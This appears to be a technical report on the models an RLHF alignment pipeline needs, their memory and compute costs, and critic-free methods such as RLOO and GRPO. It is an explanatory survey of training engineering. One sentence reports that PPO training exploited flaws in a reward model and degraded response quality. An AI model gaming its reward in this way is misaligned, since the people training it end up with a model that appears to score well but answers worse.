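# How many models an alignment pipeline for language models needs, and which designs need fewer

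## What does each model in an alignment pipeline do?

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This training gives it knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment, as engineers use the word, is further training that moves the model's responses towards what people want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model then trains on its own responses, guided by the second network's scores.

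*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the template for later pipelines by turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The method needed four models: the one that users would eventually talk to, a reward model, a critic and a frozen reference copy. Many later methods are easiest to understand as this pipeline with parts removed.

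### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to reproduce good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already follows instructions to some extent, and most of the other networks used in the later stages begin as copies of it.

Good answers take a long time to write. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of alignment goals, notes that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. So the next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. For InstructGPT, each labeler ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which produced between six and 36 pairs per ranking.

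The reward model trains on those pairs. It is a language model with its last layer swapped out: where the original layer gives a probability for every possible next token, the new one gives a single number for the whole prompt and response. Nobody tells the network what that number should be. The labels only say which response won, so training needs some link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between the two scores:

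$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Take scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives 0.73, a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the first response. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice the labeler actually made:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

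The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the first response and 1.31 if the labeler picked the second. Each training step raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong.

The labelers trained for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A one-point gap between two scores therefore indicates a labeler's choice with about as much certainty as another labeler's choice would.

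The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the data as well as 2 and 1, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting all scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. They also averaged the loss over all the pairs from one ranking and treated them as a single training example. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset instead, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily.

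The reward model scores responses in place of a human judge, at lower cost. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT used about 256,000 responses, and each needed a score during training.

### One response through the four roles

The last stage uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Training it involves three other roles, which this report calls "roles" rather than "models" because one network can sometimes fill two of them.

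| Role | Work on each response | During PPO | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes it, with a log-probability for every token | Trained | The supervised fine-tuned model |
| Reward model | Gives the finished response one score | Frozen | The supervised model with a new output layer, then trained on preference pairs |
| Critic | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Trained | A copy of the reward model |
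| Reference model | Gives its own log-probability for the same tokens | Frozen | The supervised fine-tuned model, unchanged |

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists these four as the minimum for standard PPO and mentions that some setups add more. The starting points vary in practice. InstructGPT's final reward model, for instance, started from a smaller GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say this was mostly for historical reasons and report similar results from the other starting points.

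Suppose the policy generates a 40-token response to the prompt "Why do cats purr?" (the numbers in this example are invented). As it generates each token, it records the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and these add up to −50. The reward model then takes the prompt and the finished response and gives a score of 2.0.

The reference model only reads the policy's 40 tokens and computes how probable they would have been before reinforcement learning began. If its total log-probability is −60 and the policy's is −50, the gap of 10 means that the policy now makes this response about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable as the reference model does. Part of that gap may be real improvement, but the pipeline penalizes all of it. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the gap by a coefficient β of 0.02, which here gives a penalty of 0.2 and reduces the reward from 2.0 to 1.8.

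Across all prompts $x$ and responses $y$, the policy $\pi$ trains to maximise the average of that net reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The term can be negative for a single response, which makes it a small bonus, but its average over everything the policy might write cannot be negative. InstructGPT's full objective had a third term, which kept the model training on ordinary pretraining text, because PPO alone had made it worse at some public benchmarks.

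The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It has seen a limited range of responses, and outside that range a high score may mean very little. Staying near the reference model keeps the policy closer to the kind of text on which the scores still have some meaning, but it doesn't guarantee good responses. When Santacroce and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty on a dataset of StackExchange questions, it still lowered the quality of the responses by exploiting flaws in the reward model, and models often began repeating their answers.

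The last model, the critic, predicts a net reward of 1.2 from the prompt alone. The response earned 1.8, which is 0.6 more than predicted, so PPO makes its tokens more probable. If the critic had predicted 2.5, the same response would have fallen 0.7 short, and PPO would have made its tokens less probable.

### Baseline and advantage

The critic predicts a baseline, which is the expected reward for a given prompt. The advantage is a particular response's reward minus that baseline.

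Typical scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so raw rewards are misleading. If nearly every response to one prompt scores about 5 and nearly every response to another scores about −1, then a 4 is a poor score for the first prompt and a 1 is a good score for the second. Training on raw scores would still reinforce the 4 four times as strongly as the 1.

Training needs a baseline for judging whether a reward is high or low, and a learned critic is one way to get it. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) goes slightly too far in saying that without a critic, nobody can tell whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. The same text later describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and uses the average reward over several responses to the same prompt as its baseline.

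Given enough samples, training could work without a baseline. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. Probabilities must add up to one, so adding a constant to every response's reward cannot raise them all, and the constant's effect cancels out on average. It does not cancel out in a single small batch, so the policy changes erratically.

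A learned critic also does something that one average per prompt cannot: it makes a fresh prediction at every token. Return to the cats. Halfway through the response, suppose half of the penalty has already fallen due, so that the reward still to come is 1.9. If the critic now predicts 1.7, the advantage at that token is 0.2, well below the 0.6 at the start. The critic's estimate rose during the first half of the response, which suggests that the first half did much of the good work. (Most systems refine this calculation with generalized advantage estimation, which blends the critic's predictions at several later tokens.)

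The critic can be wrong, so it trains alongside the policy. Its loss is the squared difference between the reward it predicted and the reward that followed. In the example, it predicted 1.2 at the start and should have predicted 1.8, so training slightly raises its next prediction for such a prompt. It has to keep learning because the expected reward changes as the policy improves.

### The update and the loop

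PPO usually makes several small updates from each batch of responses. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the model that generated the responses, so the advantages are slightly out of date. PPO handles this by clipping the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the response was generated. This removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a fixed range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 in InstructGPT. For a token that had a probability of 0.10, the incentive to raise it stops at 0.12 if the advantage is positive, and the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08 if the advantage is negative.

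Clipping restrains how far the policy moves within one batch from the version that generated that batch, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the initial supervised model over the whole run. Xiao and Zhu use the same symbol for both comparison policies, so a reader could think that they are one model, or that PPO needs a fifth network to store the recent policy. PPO needs no fifth network because it saves the policy's log-probabilities when the policy generates the text.

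*RPEG* (2026), a paper on the cost of training reasoning models, divides the cycle into six operations. The policy generates responses, and the reference model, the reward model and the critic each make one pass over them. Then the policy and the critic each receive an update, and the next cycle starts with responses from the updated policy. InstructGPT's batches held 512 responses, so the full run took about 500 cycles. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up PPO, also describes hundreds of cycles as typical.

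After the last cycle, the policy is the only one of the four models that users need. The team can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and run PPO again.

### "Value" in two senses, and where value classifiers fit

Reinforcement learning texts often call the critic a value model, value network or value function, but the name "critic" avoids confusion with human values. "Value" here means predicted reward, in the reward model's units. If labelers liked long answers, the reward model will probably score long answers highly, and the critic will predict high value for them. It has no separate measure of honesty, fairness or anything else people usually call values.

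The standard pipeline need not include a separate component for human values in the ordinary sense. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Yao and colleagues base a classification on this distinction. They separate following instructions, satisfying preferences that people reveal through their choices, and acting on explicit principles about what is good or bad, and they use the word "values" only for the last of these.

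Some pipelines add a component for explicit values, usually a value classifier, which identifies the values a text expresses, supports or violates. ValueNet, for example, comes with a classifier that assigns everyday ethical scenarios to the values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Delphi judges whether an action in an everyday situation is morally acceptable.

Such a model can enter the pipeline at three places, which determine the resources it needs. It can filter training data before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't need to be in memory during PPO. The SELF-ALIGN method filters data this way, but uses a general language model prompted with 16 written principles rather than a purpose-built classifier. The model can also supply a reward, in which case it has to run on every response in every cycle. Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind, had a rule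 reward model that scored responses against a written list of rules. Finally, the model can evaluate outputs after training, which is where Yao and colleagues place both ValueNet's classifier and Delphi.

### Four ways of counting models

Published claims about how many models a method needs mix at least four different counts.

One is the number of roles. Standard PPO has four, whatever hardware it runs on.

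The number of distinct networks, meaning separate sets of weights, can be smaller than the number of roles. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is often just an extra output layer on the policy, so four roles need only three networks. InstructGPT used a separate network for its critic. In one design by Santacroce and colleagues, a single full network fills all four roles using two small sets of add-on weights, known as LoRA adapters.

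For hardware costs, the most important count is the number of networks in memory at the same time, which can exceed the number of roles. *HetRL* (2025), a paper on training across mixed hardware, describes systems that hold two copies of the policy, one for generating responses and one for training.

A single round of the standard recipe requires training four models over the whole pipeline: the supervised model, the reward model, the policy and the critic. The reference model needs no separate training because it is the supervised model. A second round with fresh comparisons adds another reward model, policy and critic, which brings the total to seven, but the PPO stage still holds only four models at once.

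These counts don't measure the size of the networks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models (2025)* describes a "Four-Model Bottleneck" with a total size close to four times that of the policy, which holds when all four models are the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model, and critics of the same size, for every policy they trained, partly because larger reward models were unstable in training. The four networks total 362 billion parameters with their 175-billion-parameter policy, about twice the size of the policy alone, and 14.6 billion with their 1.3-billion-parameter policy, about eleven times its size.

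Comparing counts that include the reward model with counts that leave it out can make methods that need the same number of models look different. Lambert describes GRPO as reducing the copies of the model from three to two, the policy and the reference, and leaves the reward model out of both numbers. *TDRM* (2025), a paper on reward models, counts three models for RLOO: policy, reference and reward. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that also takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. In their usual forms, both methods drop the critic and keep the other three models, so the figures differ only because one leaves out the reward model. Lambert's figure of two is right for the whole system only when a program checks the answers instead of a reward network.

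## What does each extra model cost in memory and time?

The memory a network needs depends mostly on whether training changes its weights. A frozen network stores only the weights, at 2 bytes per parameter in the usual half-precision format. A network in training takes about 18 bytes per parameter. One common breakdown is 2 bytes for the working weights, 4 for a more precise copy that receives the updates, 4 for the gradient (which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss), and 8 for two running averages kept by AdamW, the usual update algorithm.

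At 7 billion parameters, a trained network needs 126 GB and a frozen one 14 GB. An A100, a widely used Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), holds at most 80 GB, so even supervised fine-tuning of a model this size doesn't fit on one. The table adds up the networks for four training methods. One of them, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no reward model or critic.

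| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory at 7 billion parameters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 + 14 = 140 GB |
| GRPO, with a program checking answers | Policy | Reference | 126 + 14 = 140 GB |
| GRPO, with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 126 + 14 + 14 = 154 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 126 + 126 + 14 + 14 = 280 GB |

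*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* uses the same byte counts and gets 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning, 140 GB for DPO and 280 GB for PPO. Its 140 GB figure for GRPO leaves out the reward model that its PPO figure includes, so GRPO appears to halve the memory PPO needs. When both figures include a reward model, dropping the critic saves 126 of the 280 GB, or 45%.

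PPO's four networks therefore take only 2.2 times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. The survey's totals are for training that updates every weight, and training only LoRA adapters takes much less memory. The totals also depend on the convention of counting 18 bytes per parameter. A system that stores gradients in 2 bytes needs 16 bytes per parameter, which brings PPO to 252 GB.

### What the byte count leaves out

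The survey presents its totals as lower bounds because they cover only weights, gradients and optimizer state. Training also has to hold activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. *RAST* (2025), a paper on transferring reasoning skills from small models to large ones, estimates that activations take 12 to 25 GB per GPU with gradient checkpointing, which stores some of them and recomputes the rest. *RAST* adds another 5 to 8 GB for communication buffers and other temporary data. Together these would fill about a fifth to two-fifths of an 80 GB GPU.

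Generation has its own overhead. The policy keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't recompute them for each new one. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for its size: two numbers per token for each unit of the model's width, in every layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so at 2 bytes per number the cache takes

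$$2 \times 32 \times 4096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB per token}$$

Generating 64 responses at once, each 1,000 tokens long including the prompt, takes about 34 GB for the cache, more than the reward model and the reference model together. Many newer models need less because they share parts of the cache within each layer.

The cache is needed only during generation, and most activations only during training. If the two stages take turns on the same GPUs, the GPUs don't have to hold both at once. They need only enough memory for the peak, the most that a run uses at any one moment, and a good schedule can bring the peak far below the sum of everything the run uses.

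### Why half the models don't mean half the GPU-hours

GPU-hours are the number of GPUs that a run reserves multiplied by the hours it holds them, including idle time. Part of that time goes to computation, which can be counted in forward passes. Besta and colleagues estimate that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a response takes about as much as three forward passes. If the four networks are the same size and each batch is used for one round of training, PPO needs the equivalent of roughly one forward pass to generate a response, three to run the reference model, reward model and critic on it, and six to train the policy and critic, for a total of ten. Removing the two frozen networks, the reference and reward models, halves the number of models but reduces the computation only from ten forward passes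 to eight.

The clock gives different proportions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, timed PPO with Llama 2 7B on 16 GPUs. Processing 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds: 263 for generation, 171 for training, 33 for the scoring passes and 4 for copying updated weights. So generation is about a tenth of the arithmetic but more than half of the time. (A separate profile in the same paper puts it at 80%.)

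This is because the policy can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. For each token, the GPUs have to read all 14 GB of weights from memory but do fairly little arithmetic with them. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes generation as typically limited by memory bandwidth. Large batches help because many responses share each reading of the weights.

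Hu and colleagues' timings also give a rough estimate of how much halving the number of models would save. They ran the same job on DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system in which all four models share the 16 GPUs. The whole scoring stage took 74 of 855 seconds, so removing the reward and reference models would save at most 9% of the GPU-hours. In OpenRLHF, each of those two models had two GPUs to itself, so removing them would free four of the 16 GPUs and cut up to 33 seconds, saving at most 30% of the GPU-hours. Both estimates assume that nothing else changes, but a team could save more by using the spare memory for larger batches. Scoring can also take a larger share of the time than it did in these runs with 7 billion parameters; it took 21% in OpenRLHF's run with 34 billion.

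*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the training library verl, reports an example in which generating with the policy and training it took 58.9% of the time. Removing all three helper models would therefore have saved at most 41.1% of the time in that example.

A method can also use little extra memory but a lot of extra time. DPO takes 11% more memory than supervised fine-tuning by the byte count, but it trains on preference pairs, which contain two responses each. For each pair, training the policy takes as much compute as six forward passes, and running the reference model takes two more. Supervised fine-tuning on a single response takes the equivalent of three, so a DPO run should take about 2.7 times as long. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a paper on information extraction, estimates 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO on one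 H100 GPU, a ratio of 3.0. The close match may be partly luck, since those runs used adapters and may have differed in the amount of data.

### Where the models run

The simplest arrangement puts all the models on the same GPUs and runs them in turn. Idle models can wait in the computer's main memory, which is larger and slower than GPU memory. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), a paper on a training library, reports that swapping a model with 32 billion parameters can take nearly a minute. According to the paper, this isn't a bottleneck because generation and training take tens of minutes. By then, the paper reports, the open-source versions of verl and OpenRLHF both placed all models on the same GPUs, although OpenRLHF had originally given each model its own.

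Optimizer state is also a good candidate to move to main memory, since training needs it only when it updates the weights. *RAST* counts 8 bytes per parameter for AdamW's two averages. Moving them out saves 56 GB for each trained 7-billion-parameter network, which cuts PPO's GPU memory from 280 GB to 168 GB without removing a model. Also moving out the two frozen networks between scoring passes leaves 140 GB, the table's figure for DPO.

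Hu and colleagues' example script for a 70-billion-parameter PPO run combines these methods. Four networks of that size take 2,800 GB by the full byte count, but the script uses 16 A100s with at most 1,280 GB between them. The policy shares GPUs with the reference model, the critic shares GPUs with the reward model, and the optimizer state and frozen models move to main memory.

Giving each role its own GPUs avoids the swapping and lets the critic train at the same time as the policy. But the stages still depend on one another, so some GPUs sit idle. In one layout that Sheng and colleagues describe, the policy and critic GPUs are idle a third of the time.

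If generation and training run on different GPUs, the system also has to send the updated policy to the generation GPUs every cycle, a transfer of 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Estimates of the time this takes vary widely. Sheng and colleagues, citing OpenRLHF, put it at up to 36.4% of the cycle, while Hu and colleagues' own timings for a model of that size give 2.5%. The share depends on how fast the connections are and how long the rest of the cycle takes. *RLHFless* (2026) still lists the transfer among the main bottlenecks and reduces it by placing the busiest generation workers close to the GPUs that train the policy.

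Frozen models can also run on a remote scoring server, which receives text and returns numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches such a system for a 70-billion-parameter policy on 72 GPUs. The design assigns 32 GPUs to generation, 32 to training, and eight to a scoring group that holds the reward and reference models. Both models use 8-bit weights, which halves each from 140 GB to 70 GB. This is a design exercise, and nobody measured its speed. It allots no GPUs to a critic, though the update it describes is PPO. A critic would fit poorly in the scoring group because it has to train.

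Asynchronous training can save time by using a second copy of the policy to generate the next batch while the first trains on the previous one. The second copy needs no gradients or optimizer state, so for a 7-billion-parameter policy it takes 14 GB in half precision. But the policy then trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself, which *WeChat-YATT* warns can make it converge on a worse result.

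Better scheduling can matter as much as removing a model. OpenRLHF ran PPO 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a tuned DeepSpeed-Chat with the same four model roles. Hu and colleagues credit both model placement and faster generation software. Sheng and colleagues report speedups of 1.53 to 20.57 times over earlier systems. Besta and colleagues cite a gain of up to 3.7 times for RLHFuse, which starts scoring short responses while the policy is still generating long ones.

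*ReFlow* (2026), one of the newest systems, processed data 1.56 to 2.06 times as fast as its competitors with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 1.19 to 1.57 times as fast with 32 billion. Part of that gain comes from reusing old responses in training, so the policy has to generate fewer new ones. These are all developers' tests of their own systems, so the exact factors are somewhat uncertain. Besta and colleagues point out that most placement and overlap schemes reduce waiting without changing the total amount of computation.

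### Engineering effort

Building and maintaining these pipelines also takes work that gigabytes and GPU-hours don't measure. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* lists five to seven main settings to tune for supervised fine-tuning, two to four more for DPO, and at least 12 for PPO. PPO's settings also interact. For example, longer responses may let the policy explore more, but they make the rewards noisier and take more memory.

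Extra models also make the code harder to maintain. Sheng and colleagues complain that in earlier systems, changing how one model exchanged data meant rewriting the code for every model that depended on it. Hu and colleagues had to fix bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat before they could use it for comparison. Shrinking a critic from 7 billion parameters to 1 billion saves a lot of memory, but the team still has the same settings to tune and connections to maintain.

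### Reward models and critics of other sizes

The table assumes equal sizes for simplicity. The reward model and the critic can differ from the policy in size and internal structure, because the policy's update uses only the numbers they return. The reference model is much more constrained, because it has to give probabilities for the policy's own tokens.

A policy and reference model of 7 billion parameters each, with a critic and reward model of 1 billion each, need 126 + 14 + 18 + 2 = 160 GB. That is only 6 GB more than GRPO needs with a full-size reward model, even though this setup keeps the critic. With InstructGPT's largest policy, the same byte counts per parameter give a total of about 3,620 GB, of which the much smaller critic and reward model account for 3%.

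The critic and reward model can also be larger than the policy. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic and reward model of 70 billion each for better alignment. Such a run needs 1,540 GB, of which the critic takes 1,260 GB. The total is 5.5 times what PPO needs with four equal networks. A team that wants the larger reward model could use it with a smaller critic. But it could not then start the critic from the reward model's weights, as Hu and colleagues recommend, because that requires two networks of the same shape.

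## How can reinforcement learning do without a critic?

When all four networks are the same size, the critic needs by far the most computing resources of PPO's three helper models. It provides a baseline, but simpler calculations can do that too. Most of the methods described below use the average reward of other responses as the baseline, and one generates an extra response just for comparison.

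### Why a baseline doesn't bias the update

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 on which these methods build, samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes this response more probable, and the reward sets the size and sign of the step. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ replaces $R$ with $R - b$. Averaged over all the responses the policy might write, the subtracted part is

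$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, b(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = b(x) \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step works because $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \pi / \pi$. The second works because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The baseline can move outside the sum only if it doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that a baseline may use the prompt, or anything else that is independent of the sampled response once the prompt is fixed. Using each response's own reward as its baseline would be an extreme violation, because every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

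A small example shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, that earn rewards of 5 and 4. If a single weight sets the log-odds between them, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, a sample moves the weight by either +2.5 or −2.0. The average step of +0.25 is in the right direction, but half the steps go the wrong way. With a baseline of 4.5, both samples give +0.25. The noise doesn't cancel completely in real policies, but a baseline close to the expected reward still removes much of it.

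### Four replacements for the critic

The reward model scores only finished responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that training can therefore treat a whole response as one action, with one baseline per prompt instead of one per token. Their main method was REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples $K$ responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others:

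$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The baseline leaves out the response's own reward, so it meets the condition exactly. Each response is used to train the policy, and its reward is also used in the baselines of the other responses.

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generates one extra response per prompt by always taking the most probable next token, and uses its reward as the baseline. This greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current policy, so it meets the condition too. Generating and scoring it takes extra compute, and the policy doesn't train on it. In the paper's measurements with Llama 2 7B, the critic and everything needed to train it took 46% of PPO's GPU memory, close to the 45% from the byte count. ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO. Dropping the critic removed its training time and left room for larger batches, and unlike PPO, ReMax didn't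 need to move optimizer state off the GPUs.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and argued for dropping the critic because a critic is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, including the response's own, from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

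*REINFORCE++* (2025) takes the mean and standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch instead of one prompt's group. Each response's own reward is part of that mean, which introduces a bias, but the bias shrinks as the batch grows. In a batch of 1,024, each reward has a weight of about 0.1% in the mean.

Suppose the policy answers a math question four times and gets it right, wrong, wrong and right. A program gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

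| Method | Baseline | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Mean of the other three: 1/3 or 2/3 | +2/3 | −2/3 |
| GRPO before division | Mean of all four: 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO | The same, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| ReMax, if the greedy response is right | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| REINFORCE++, if 80% of the batch is right | 0.8, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.4 | +0.5 | −2 |

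The ReMax and REINFORCE++ rows depend on rewards from outside the group. If the greedy response had been wrong, ReMax would have given the right answers +1 and the wrong ones 0. REINFORCE++ compares each answer with the batch average, and this question is harder than average, so it penalizes the wrong answers heavily.

GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline. But the only effect is to shrink every advantage by the same factor. With $\bar r$ as the mean of the group and $\bar r_{-i}$ as the mean of the others,

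$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (K-1)\,\bar r_{-i}}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\right)$$

For four responses the factor is 3/4, and 3/4 of 2/3 is 0.5, as in the table. Lambert derives the same equivalence and notes that a constant factor like this normally doesn't matter. A slightly higher learning rate would cancel it.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. With groups of 64 answers, a question with a single right answer initially carries 6% as much total weight (the sum of the advantages, ignoring signs) as one that the policy gets right half the time. The division raises this to 25%, and does the same for a question with a single wrong answer. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions with little variation in reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, but Lambert points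 out that it then gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the most useful ones. REINFORCE++ divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't reweight prompts in this way.

### What the policy gives up

RLOO and GRPO have no critic to make token-by-token predictions, so they give every token in a response the same advantage (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026, *ARCA*). If a long solution goes wrong in its last line, training also makes the correct steps before it less probable. This should even out, because good steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but it takes more samples.

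Some methods give tokens separate credit without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a process reward model, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step onwards. Lafuente-Mercado instead weights tokens by how much a LoRA adapter changes the policy's internal state at each one. This was competitive with the alternatives in a small test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but this is not strong evidence that it helps.

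RLOO and GRPO also get no training signal from a group in which every response earns the same reward. If all four answers in a group are right, the baseline is 1 and every advantage is 0. With a policy that gets a question right 90% of the time, this kind of uniform group occurs 66% of the time with four responses and 43% of the time with eight. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so the problem mostly affects training with right-or-wrong checks. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. The policy still has to generate the groups that DAPO discards, and generation is often the slowest part of training.

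With REINFORCE++, four right answers in the example above would each get +0.5 instead of zero. But if the policy always gets that question right, those updates cancel out on average and only add noise.

### Larger groups mean fewer prompts

Sampling several responses to each prompt leaves room for fewer distinct prompts in a batch. Choi and colleagues work out the cost for a batch of $B$ responses, made up of $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each. Every response gives a slightly different estimate of the gradient. Some of the variation is between responses to the same prompt (covariance $\Sigma_w$), and the rest is between prompts ($\Sigma_b$). Averaging over $m$ responses to one prompt reduces only the variation within that prompt, while averaging over $n$ prompts reduces both kinds:

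$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Sigma_b + \frac{\Sigma_w}{m}\right) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

For a fixed $B$, the within-prompt part stays the same, and the between-prompt part grows in proportion to $m$. If the variation within prompts is four times the variation between them, going from one response per prompt to eight raises the total from $5/B$ to $12/B$, a factor of 2.4.

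In RLOO, a larger group gives a more accurate baseline, but the formula assumes that the baseline is the same for every group size. With two responses, each baseline is a single reward, and the variance of an advantage is double what it would be with a perfect baseline. With eight responses, it is only 14% higher. With one response, there are no others to form a baseline from. So the formula shows the drawback of larger groups, but it can't give the best group size.

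Choi and colleagues compared gradient noise with one and with eight responses per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, keeping the total number of responses fixed. In both cases the baselines came from eight separate responses generated beforehand, so the baselines' accuracy couldn't affect the result. Eight responses per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients, and the gap was wider when the data covered several subjects than when it was all math.

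The effect on finished models is less clear. In the same paper, Choi and colleagues used equal compute to train models on six kinds of reasoning task, using RLOO with two responses per prompt and DAPO with eight. With Qwen3-4B, RLOO averaged 56.4 across 17 benchmarks and DAPO averaged 56.8. With an OLMo 3 model, the averages were 48.3 and 48.0. The methods practically tied, even though RLOO's baselines were much noisier. Choi and colleagues suggest that RLOO's extra prompts made up for the noise. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, such as DAPO's filter. Their own method, POISE, keeps two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline from the policy's internal states.

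### The original evidence for dropping the critic

A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so there is less noise to remove when training it with REINFORCE. Earlier work had found REINFORCE too noisy for language models, but Ahmadian and colleagues argued that those results came from policies with random or weak starting points.

One experiment varied λ, a setting in PPO that controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's later predictions instead of the reward that followed. The final reward was highest at λ = 1, which uses only the actual reward and subtracts the critic's prediction as a baseline, and it fell steadily as λ decreased. PPO's clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

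The main experiments used Pythia-6.9B on a summarization dataset (TL;DR), and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the datasets' reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Learned baseline | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
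| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average of rewards | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

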